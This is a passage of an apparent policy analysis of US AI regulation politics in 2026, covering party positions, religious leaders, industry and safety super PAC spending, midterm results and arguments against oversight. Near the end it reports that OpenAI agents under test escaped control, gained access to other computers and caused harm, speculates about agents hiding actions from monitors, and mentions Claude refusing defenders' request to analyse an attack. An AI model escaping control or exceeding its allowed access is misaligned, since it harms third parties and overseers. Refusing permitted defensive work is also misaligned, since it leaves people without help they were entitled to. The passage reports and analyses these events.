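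Party still predicts which politicians are seen at briefings on AI risk. Sanders invited members of both parties to Hinton's September briefing, and Kennedy was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴* (2026). Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI endangering humanity deserved to be taken seriously. Other Republicans were working on the subject less visibly. Nathaniel Moran of Texas had introduced a bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would allow the government to order a shutdown if necessary. Ted Cruz, the main defender of the 2025 moratorium, said he hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risk and was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz's position may have changed less than it appears, because a federal law on catastrophic risk could also limit the states.

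Sanders had warned for years about job losses and the power of a few rich owners. He used the attention around the briefing to announce a bill prohibiting artificial superintelligence. Since Democrats won the House, others have adopted his language. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Investigations may come well before any law, because Trump can veto bills but not subpoenas.

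Republicans may now have reasons to change position too. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

Gavin Newsom is a good example of changed incentives. He vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later, but never claimed to have become more afraid of AI in between. Signing SB 53 let Newsom, who had national ambitions, defy Trump, whose party had just tried to cancel state AI laws. Around the same time, Newsom vetoed a bill restricting children's use of chatbots because he thought it might amount to a total ban, and signed a milder one. His preferences on AI bills seem to have stayed much the same, while SB 53 offered him more political credit with fewer political drawbacks.

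### Popes and pastors

The Vatican is the best example of a long-held view that later drew news coverage. In 2020 it launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary principles that Microsoft and IBM signed. In December 2023 Pope Francis went further, using his message for the World Day of Peace to urge countries to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. In June 2024 he told the leaders of the G7 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and asked them to ban lethal autonomous weapons. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, warned about the concentration of AI in a few powerful companies.

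Leo XIV continued this after his election in May 2025. He said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and AI was bringing another. By September 2026 he was urging new rules to "disarm" AI, according to a headline carried by The Irish Times in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Scientists and company heads were by then asking for international limits too, but the Vatican had asked for its treaty almost three years earlier, so its support is poor evidence that the campaigners have lately persuaded anyone new.

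American evangelicals have mostly asked for less. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution calling on government, industry and church leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump, supporting rapid progress on useful tools but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They appealed to his leadership and did not ask for a particular law, which suited a president who dislikes regulation. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima the next year.

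These leaders have some access to the White House. Vance, a Catholic, said in May 2025 that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI but that the Church was. Trump's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force, quoted in WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), lists religious organisations among the groups the force will deal with. But the force's main task is to keep America ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty Francis wanted.

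## The organised opposition and the money spent on the 2026 elections

The companies and investors who oppose binding rules on AI can ask for a meeting at the White House, as pastors can, but they can also pay for lobbyists and election advertising. Few of them object to every rule. Most say they would accept a single, light federal law that overrides state laws, but they differ over which rules would hurt them most.

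### What the opponents stand to lose

Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI and in many younger AI companies. A start-up's value depends mostly on how fast investors expect it to grow, so a law that delayed products could reduce the value of much of the firm's portfolio. A law that applied only to the few largest developers would harm the firm less, though it could still reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI.

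Meta trains large models, but it also offers chatbots to a huge number of people, including teenagers. State laws on children's safety probably threaten its business more than rules about catastrophic risks do, which may be why its super PACs concentrate on state races. Nvidia would have few duties under a law like SB 53, because it mainly sells chips to the companies that train frontier models. But it would lose sales if governments tightened export controls, blocked data centres or made its customers train more slowly.

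CCIA and TechNet are trade bodies for technology companies, many of which also lobby for themselves. A trade body can publicly attack a bill while its members stay on good terms with the bill's author. The US Chamber of Commerce has a much broader membership. Most of its members buy AI rather than build it, so they have more to fear from laws on how employers and lenders use AI, such as Colorado's, than from audits of frontier developers.

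Most small developers would fall below the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Their larger worry is that liability would stop big companies from releasing the open models that many start-ups build their products on. Business groups raised the same concern about SB 1047.

### Lobbying and subpoenas

OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026), a report from the public broadcaster NPR, cites this figure and discloses that Anthropic supports NPR financially. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice what it had spent a year earlier.

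The $50.9 million includes lobbying by Meta and Alphabet on privacy, competition and tax as well as AI. At the rates above, OpenAI's share was probably small. Lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took. Anthropic, which was asking for stricter rules, spent more than OpenAI that quarter, so a rise in lobbying does not necessarily mean more opposition to oversight.

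In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring to send subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home at dinner time. He said it asked for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

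Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed it. That was a fair reason to question FLI, which had taken money from Musk, but a weaker reason to ask Encode for messages about a state bill. The subpoenas could have discouraged critics whatever OpenAI intended, because a group with a handful of staff has to find and pay a lawyer to answer one.

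### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the largest election network on the AI industry's side. Its founders launched it in August 2025 and modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a large fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few critics. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's 2024 spending at about $200 million and notes that Congress later passed a major bill the cryptocurrency industry wanted. The two networks share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of technology writer Molly White's tracker based on federal filings.

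Money moves through the AI network in four steps.

1. A few donors give to Leading the Future. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them in September 2025.
2. Leading the Future passes the money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.
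3. Think Big and American Mission buy television advertisements, leaflets and text messages for or against candidates.
4. A separate 501(c)(4), Build American AI, campaigns on the issue itself and organises supporters.

Splitting the money by party lets the network appeal to both Republican and Democratic voters. A Republican who sees an advertisement from American Mission may never learn that the same donors are also paying to elect Democrats.

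The advertisements seldom mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that called Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior" and referred to AI only indirectly, through his support for technology investment to "defeat China". *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs by August, and that most did not discuss AI. This makes sense if the donors are trying to influence politicians more than voters, because a legislator considering an AI bill only has to know who paid for the advertisements. White told NPR that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

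In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for disclosure, announced a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission pay suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spend their money. If the allegation is correct, the public can see that the network paid for a race but not whom it hired.

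Meta has its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which Gold (2025) describes in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* as partly an effort to counter state regulation of AI. Meta's super PACs planned to spend $65 million on state-level candidates, according to New York Times reporting cited by Jenkins, and Meta and Google together created a $10 million committee for California's legislature. Another group, Innovation Council Action, announced a $100 million campaign to support Trump's AI agenda, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of it spending directly on federal elections.

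### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Brad Carson of ARI and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up the rival network in late 2025. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit. It works with three super PACs: the bipartisan Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic races, and Defending Our Values for Republican ones. The structure is similar to Leading the Future's, except that the non-profit supplies most of the election money.

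Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million that July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. Public First Action nevertheless supplied about $23 million of the $29 million that its two party super PACs had raised by the end of September, judging by the filings in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). If the group respected Anthropic's condition, that $23 million came from other donors, most of whom it has not named. Anthropic's gifts could still help the group's election spending indirectly, by paying for public education and so freeing other money for elections.

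Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises this secrecy because the network asks AI companies to disclose more about themselves. It also points out that the public knows who Leading the Future's main backers are. That comparison is fair for the super PACs, but Build American AI's donors are as hard to identify as Public First Action's.

The named donors mostly work at Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May, and Jan Leike, who moved there from OpenAI, gave $400,000, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. According to White's tracker, critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that suit its business. Anthropic already publishes safety plans, so a law that forced its rivals to do the same would require little change from it. But Anthropic would face the heaviest duties under any such law, and most of its employees could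 have left the donations to Amodei.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. CNBC found that both support some protection for children, and both accept that a federal law might override state laws. Carson calls such preemption natural if Congress first passes a comprehensive law. Leading the Future supports the weakened version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed, and Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, denies that the group opposes state laws in general. The networks mainly disagree about how strict a federal law must be before it replaces state laws.

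Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that two Democratic organisers started in June 2026, is more hostile to the industry. Its backers include union members, safety researchers, current and former OpenAI employees, and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The OpenAI employees gave money to defeat candidates whom OpenAI's president had helped to fund. Union members may gain workers' rights from the laws the group wants, but the OpenAI employees have no obvious financial reason to give.

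### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, once worked for the software company Palantir. In October 2025 he entered the primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. A month later Leading the Future made him its first target, although he was not then close to being the front-runner (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). An early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

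Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $15 million supporting him, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen added $3.3 million, and Guardrails Alliance added $285,000. The AI groups on his side outspent the one against him by more than two to one.

Bores finished second on 23 June, behind Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher, who had been the favourite, won with 39 percent of the vote and benefited from $10 million given by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too. In his victory speech, he told both sets of AI donors that he would not take his cues from them.

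So neither network got what it most wanted. Leading the Future kept one supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, but another won the seat. Public First had hoped to show that it could protect a legislator who writes an AI law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that each network was also sending a signal to other politicians. By that standard Leading the Future did slightly better, because the legislator it attacked lost.

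The attacks may also have helped Bores. Calvin told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and ended within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's group, Encode, is not neutral, but NPR also reported that the advertising mainly raised Bores's profile. No one can tell how much of his rise came from anger at the attacks and how much from the $15 million that Public First spent praising him. Legislators elsewhere could conclude from the race that a candidate can withstand the industry's spending, or that doing so takes $18 million from allies.

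### The results in November

Bloomberg's count, carried by NDTV Profit two days after the election, gives each network's spending and success.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Share elected | 85 percent, or up to 90 percent | 59 percent |

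One of the uncalled races was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future supported the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Leading the Future's final total must be between 41 and 43, well ahead of Public First's. But these figures are weak evidence of which network was better at winning elections.

Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. Many held safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Both had Trump's endorsement and won their March primaries outright with more than half the vote. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that their races were never close. The network did worse when it took bigger risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, also in March.

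Counting candidates also hides how unevenly the networks spread their money. Bores, who lost, was one of 17 candidates, but he received 57 percent of the direct spending that Public First's super PACs reported in federal races.

The two networks concentrated on primaries. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into them, and that by 29 October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. This was a sensible way to spend money, because in a safe district the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Most of the November victories were therefore settled months earlier. Carson had said in the summer that his group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but it ended up backing only 17 candidates.

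In South Carolina the industry did spend money on a contested general election. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC for supporters of data centres, spent between $4.8 million and $5.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whom Trump had handpicked. That was about 8 percent of the two networks' direct spending in filings up to late November, so the final share for contested general-election races must be somewhat higher than Sledge's 5 percent. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

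Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". That may be true, but Republicans lost almost everywhere that year. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no special connection to AI, spent more than $558 million, and its candidates lost all of its top five races. The AI money reached Graham late, when she was already in trouble, so it may have been more a response to her weakness than a cause of her defeat.

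The same wave helped some of Public First's Democrats. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a competitive congressional seat there after the network spent about $600,000 against his Republican opponent. The network also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, another author of AI legislation, who won his race for Congress in San Francisco. But most of Public First's Republicans in competitive seats lost, including Scott Singer of Florida, who was beaten by Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries.

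Primaries and contests within one party are better tests of whether spending changes results, because a national swing affects both candidates equally. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly held off a progressive challenger in March. That money could well have decided the race, though this can't be confirmed. In California, Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a fellow Democrat. Progressives had other reasons to want Gomez out, so AI may have had little to do with his defeat.

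A candidate who wins may not do what their donors hoped. Both networks paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on him, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules. Public First had advertised his apparent opposition to preemption, so it seems to have predicted his position more accurately.

### Why the totals differ

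News reports give very different totals for the same two networks because they count different things.

| Network | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | The network's own claim in April, which includes its non-profit and probably pledges |
| Leading the Future | About $76 million | Outside gifts to its super PACs |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Bloomberg's count of its midterm spending |
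| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Direct spending for or against federal candidates, in filings to late November |
| Public First | $80 million | The network's own claim for money raised by June |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Its own figure for midterm spending |
| Public First | $26.4 million | Direct spending by its two party super PACs, in filings to 1 December |

NOTUS reported that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates, including non-profits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. But its super PACs told the election commission that they had raised $50.8 million and had $49.6 million left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), so they had spent about $1 million. Either the non-profits spent more than $50 million within a few months, or the $125 million included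 money that donors had only promised. Bloomberg's later description of the $140 million as "committed" suggests that at least part of it was promised money.

Transfers between PACs can also inflate a total. White's tracker gives a combined total of $80.8 million for the three older super PACs. That seems to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future passed it to Think Big. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) shows that Think Big received $5.5 million in 2025, and its only listed outside donor is the investor Ron Conway, who gave $500,000. Without the double counting, the total is about $76 million, of which Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million.

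The smaller spending figures cover only what super PACs report spending directly to support or oppose federal candidates. They exclude governors' races, gifts to other committees, staff, and most of what the non-profits spend on issue advertising. This probably explains why Public First claims more than twice as much spending as the filings show. The filings are easier to check, but they leave out a large part of both campaigns.

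Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that Anthropic had given $20 million, a quarter of the group's total. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Anthropic's share at half, but Scripps seems to have compared Anthropic's gifts up to September with the total from June.

Even the largest figures are modest by the standards of 2026. Musk spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry $166 million.

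### Brockman, Conway and 2028

In September, Brockman backed out of a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, according to New York Times reporting relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Bloomberg attributes the decision to heavy pressure from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory rules that month, and it would have been awkward for Brockman, its president, to keep funding attacks on people who had written such rules. Whatever his reason, withholding $25 million is better evidence of a change than a statement would be, though he did not give an equal amount to the other side or ask for his first $25 million back.

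Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Andreessen and Horowitz, who supplied two-thirds of the money, have not pulled back in the same way.

Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million and intends to spend in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates backed by the industry. Carson, who raises money for AI safety, predicted to Miller and colleagues that the issue would be a litmus test for politicians of both parties in 2028. Candidates of both parties now have reason to hesitate before accepting the industry's help.

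Leading the Future, the industry's network, has an easier task in Congress than its opponents. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Public First therefore has to help assemble a House majority, 60 senators and a president willing to sign, while Leading the Future can succeed by persuading 41 senators to hold out for a weaker bill. Its allies in safe seats may be more useful for that than as evidence that it can win elections. But some of them have already asked for federal guardrails, including Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates on whom it spent the most.

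## The arguments against oversight and the replies

An industry network that needs only 41 senators still has to give them reasons to oppose oversight. Some of the arguments are good, regardless of who pays to spread them, but most are much stronger against some demands than others. For example, a licence might delay a product by months, while a duty to report incidents requires very little of a developer until something goes wrong.

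### Conflicting state laws

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade body CCIA, makes the fullest economic case in its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). He argues that a firm selling AI-assisted accounting might have to certify one model for California and another for New York. If the two states' rules conflicted, its staff in each state might be unable to use the same tool together. Developers would spend time on state-specific features instead of improving their products, and a single state that let people sue could deter insurers from covering a whole category of tools.

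At the December panel that Keith reported on, CCIA head Matt Schruers gave the example of some existing online safety laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI rules.

Wagener estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government from 2026 to 2035. Only $39 billion of that comes from lower spending, because he expects contractors to use more AI, become 3 percent more productive and charge less. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. To calculate it, Wagener takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, phases in that gain year by year, and multiplies the extra output by 17.3 percent, the share of GDP that the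 government usually collects.

But Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, and Wagener attributes all of it to preemption. His figure is therefore right only if AI would add nothing to American output for ten years while state laws stayed in force. Yet he writes only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond that period. The total would be much lower if preemption accounted for a smaller share of the effect.

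| Share of AI's growth credited to preemption | Extra tax revenue | Procurement savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as CCIA assumes | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Half | $281 billion | $39 billion | About $320 billion |
| A fifth | $112 billion | $39 billion | About $151 billion |
| None | $0 | $39 billion | $39 billion |

A fifth may be closer to Wagener's own view, since his procurement estimate assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20 percent. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the total much lower, at up to $269 billion, of which $204 billion was tax. He assumed a flat $120 billion of extra output each year in that May paper, but let the yearly gain grow to $659 billion in November. Neither estimate subtracts the value of any harm that state laws might prevent.

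Conflicting rules could still be expensive, though how much is unknown. But the main state laws on frontier models already resemble one another. Alan Butler of EPIC argued at the panel that if Congress matched the strongest state protections, ordinary preemption could resolve direct contradictions. Companies would then have nearly a single standard, though a stricter one than CCIA wants.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, which will allow a better test than Wagener's calculation. Economists could compare how quickly similar businesses adopt AI in strict and lenient states, and count the products that developers withhold from the strict ones. Small differences would suggest that the $561 billion figure is much too high.

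### The race with China

Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) gives the military version of this argument. It argues that an American slowdown would not bind Chinese military laboratories, and that defenders of computer systems need models at least as capable as their attackers'. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which the company tried to use Anthropic's Claude to analyse the attack and turned to a Chinese model when Claude refused.

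The refusal is a good example of the harm safety restrictions can do. The article blames the kind of rules that Anthropic now wants, but no American law required Claude to refuse. Testing a model or letting an evaluator into the building would not stop a developer from helping the victims of an attack. A law could even require developers to give trusted defenders access.

The argument is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. A one-year pause could use up the whole American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. His proposed waiting period is less risky. Two waits of 60 to 90 days in a year would total four to six months, and the actual delay should be shorter because research with older models could continue. Audits and incident reports can be done with almost no delay.

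Supporters of a longer slowdown also reply that the United States could lengthen its lead by denying Chinese developers the best chips, or that the two countries could agree by treaty to slow down together. According to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026), Altman called in September for both American regulation and a compact between Washington and Beijing. Export controls may make a treaty harder to reach, because a Chinese government that sees them as an attempt to hold China back has less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together. But it might also accept a limit on training in exchange for access to chips.

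The size of the American lead over China matters to these arguments, and Amodei's account of it comes from someone with a stake in the debate. Outside testers could help measure the lead by running the best American and Chinese models on the same unpublished tasks every few months. They should also track whether Chinese developers slow down when American companies do. If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would shrink less than opponents of oversight fear.

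### Rules that protect the largest companies

In October 2025, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) supports the charge by arguing that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can easily absorb and a start-up cannot. Liability, which Amodei's September essay did not mention, would cost Anthropic more because it grows with what a product does. As a warning, the Townhall article cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a single new major airline.

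Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that it gets some of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine adds that Anthropic has hired Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

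The bills that legislatures have considered mostly avoid burdening start-ups. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and they can afford an auditor. California's SB 53 also imposes its full duties only on large developers. The Townhall article names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but says that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year. In his second essay, Amodei also opposed shielding companies from liability.

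This argument applies better to a private agreement to slow down. A law binds every company above its threshold, and courts can review it, but competitors who agree among themselves how fast to move may protect their positions on terms that nobody else sees. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The case had been public for barely two months by late November, and the accusation is not evidence that any agreement exists.

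Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This covers lobbying for weak rules as well as for rules that only the largest companies can afford. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

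Most of these experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted this was happening. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as an important means of influence, including the claim that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Most did not think American policy reflected regulatory capture yet.

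The study cannot settle the dispute about Anthropic and OpenAI, because its sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. One sceptic argued that AI companies had no reason to build barriers around their products, because the products were not yet a commercial success. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it is much weaker since Anthropic's record share sale. Another expert suggested that a large company may want a law that requires its existing practices, so that its competitors must pay for them too. This motive fits Anthropic well.

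*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to a slower route to regulatory capture, in which officials who know little about a new technology depend on the dominant companies to explain it. Audits and thresholds do not prevent this, but better-paid technical staff in government might.

Lobbying over thresholds would be the most useful evidence of a company's motive. A company that wanted to keep small rivals out would ask legislators to lower the revenue and computing thresholds so that the rules covered those rivals. OpenAI did the opposite in September, when it asked for rules on only the few most powerful developers. If OpenAI or Anthropic later presses for lower thresholds, Sacks's case will look much stronger.

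### Whether the dangers are speculative

Yann LeCun and others doubt that language models will reach human-level intelligence. One respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Townhall also lists failed alarms. For example, it says a 2013 Oxford study predicted that AI would take half of all jobs within 20 years, but that American employment has instead grown by 19 million.

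The same article compares the Hugging Face incident to a crash test. If the dummy goes through the windscreen, engineers improve the seat belt, and nobody bans cars. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the agents were taking a test. But crash tests happen on a closed track, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the agents' test.

The incident shows that today's agents can cooperate in doing serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, and that a leading developer can miss it. Both points hold even if LeCun's doubts about human-level intelligence are correct.

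The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. To kill everyone, AI would have to pursue something incompatible with human survival, escape control for good, gain the means to kill on an enormous scale, and defeat every attempt to stop it. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. They briefly escaped control and gained some access to other computers, but there is no sign that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely in June 2026 could reasonably raise their estimate slightly after the July incident and still think it unlikely.

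Specialists disagree about which AI risks are most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent, followed by centralised power at 23.5 percent, disinformation at 22.1 percent and dangerous capabilities at 21.6 percent. These figures support neither the claim that there is a consensus about loss of control nor the claim that the subject is a fringe concern.

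If LeCun is right that escapes are mainly bad engineering, they should become rarer as companies improve their isolation and monitoring, even while the models become more capable. If the campaigners are right that capability itself is the problem, agents should keep finding new ways out, and some should start hiding their actions from the people monitoring them. Regulators would need honest incident reports to tell which is happening, so the sceptics' argument is a reason to support the incident-reporting part of the FRONTIER Act.

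### Power in the hands of government

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator because too many people would want to use the regulator's power. If AI can do much of the work of lawyers, teachers, doctors and bankers, their professions and industries will have strong reasons to ask the regulator to restrict it. This could happen without corruption, since each group could sincerely argue that it was concerned about quality or safety. The public could lose cheap legal advice or medical help without ever learning what it had missed.

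Politicians could also use oversight to censor. A language model answers questions about history, religion and elections, so an official who can block a model for being unsafe may be tempted to decide that some of its answers are unsafe. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less certain how far that protection extends to a model's weights, which no human wrote and hardly anyone can read.

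Rules designed for models that stay under their developer's control would harm open models most. For example, a developer could not meet the shutdown requirement in Moran and Lieu's bill once other people had copies of its model. Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center writes in Townhall that open-weight models already handle more than a third of the text that businesses process with AI. A badly written rule could remove the main alternative to a few closed suppliers.

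The Trump administration has strengthened this argument in a way that conservative opponents of regulation seldom mention. Without any new AI law, it put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. An administration that wants to favour or punish a company evidently has the tools to do so even if AI stays unregulated. A statute could restrain officials if it listed the grounds for intervening, limited how long an order lasts and let companies appeal to a court. The FRONTIER Act limits how long a suspension lasts, but the commerce secretary, who works for the president, would impose the suspension.

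Disclosure and incident reporting carry far less of this risk than licensing, because they do not let an official approve or forbid a model's output. Using private verifiers also limits the government's direct control over models to some degree, though it again raises the problem of who pays the verifiers. Ossowski cites a Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans did not trust the government to regulate AI and 60 percent did not trust the companies. He concludes that competition should regulate AI instead, but the figures support using outside assessors at least as well.

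The best evidence would come from how officials actually use such powers. If suspensions were rare, followed a documented danger and held up in court, that would show the fear was exaggerated, while repeated orders against companies that had annoyed the president would confirm it. By then the power would be hard to take back, which is a good reason to set its limits in advance.

### Attention to present harms

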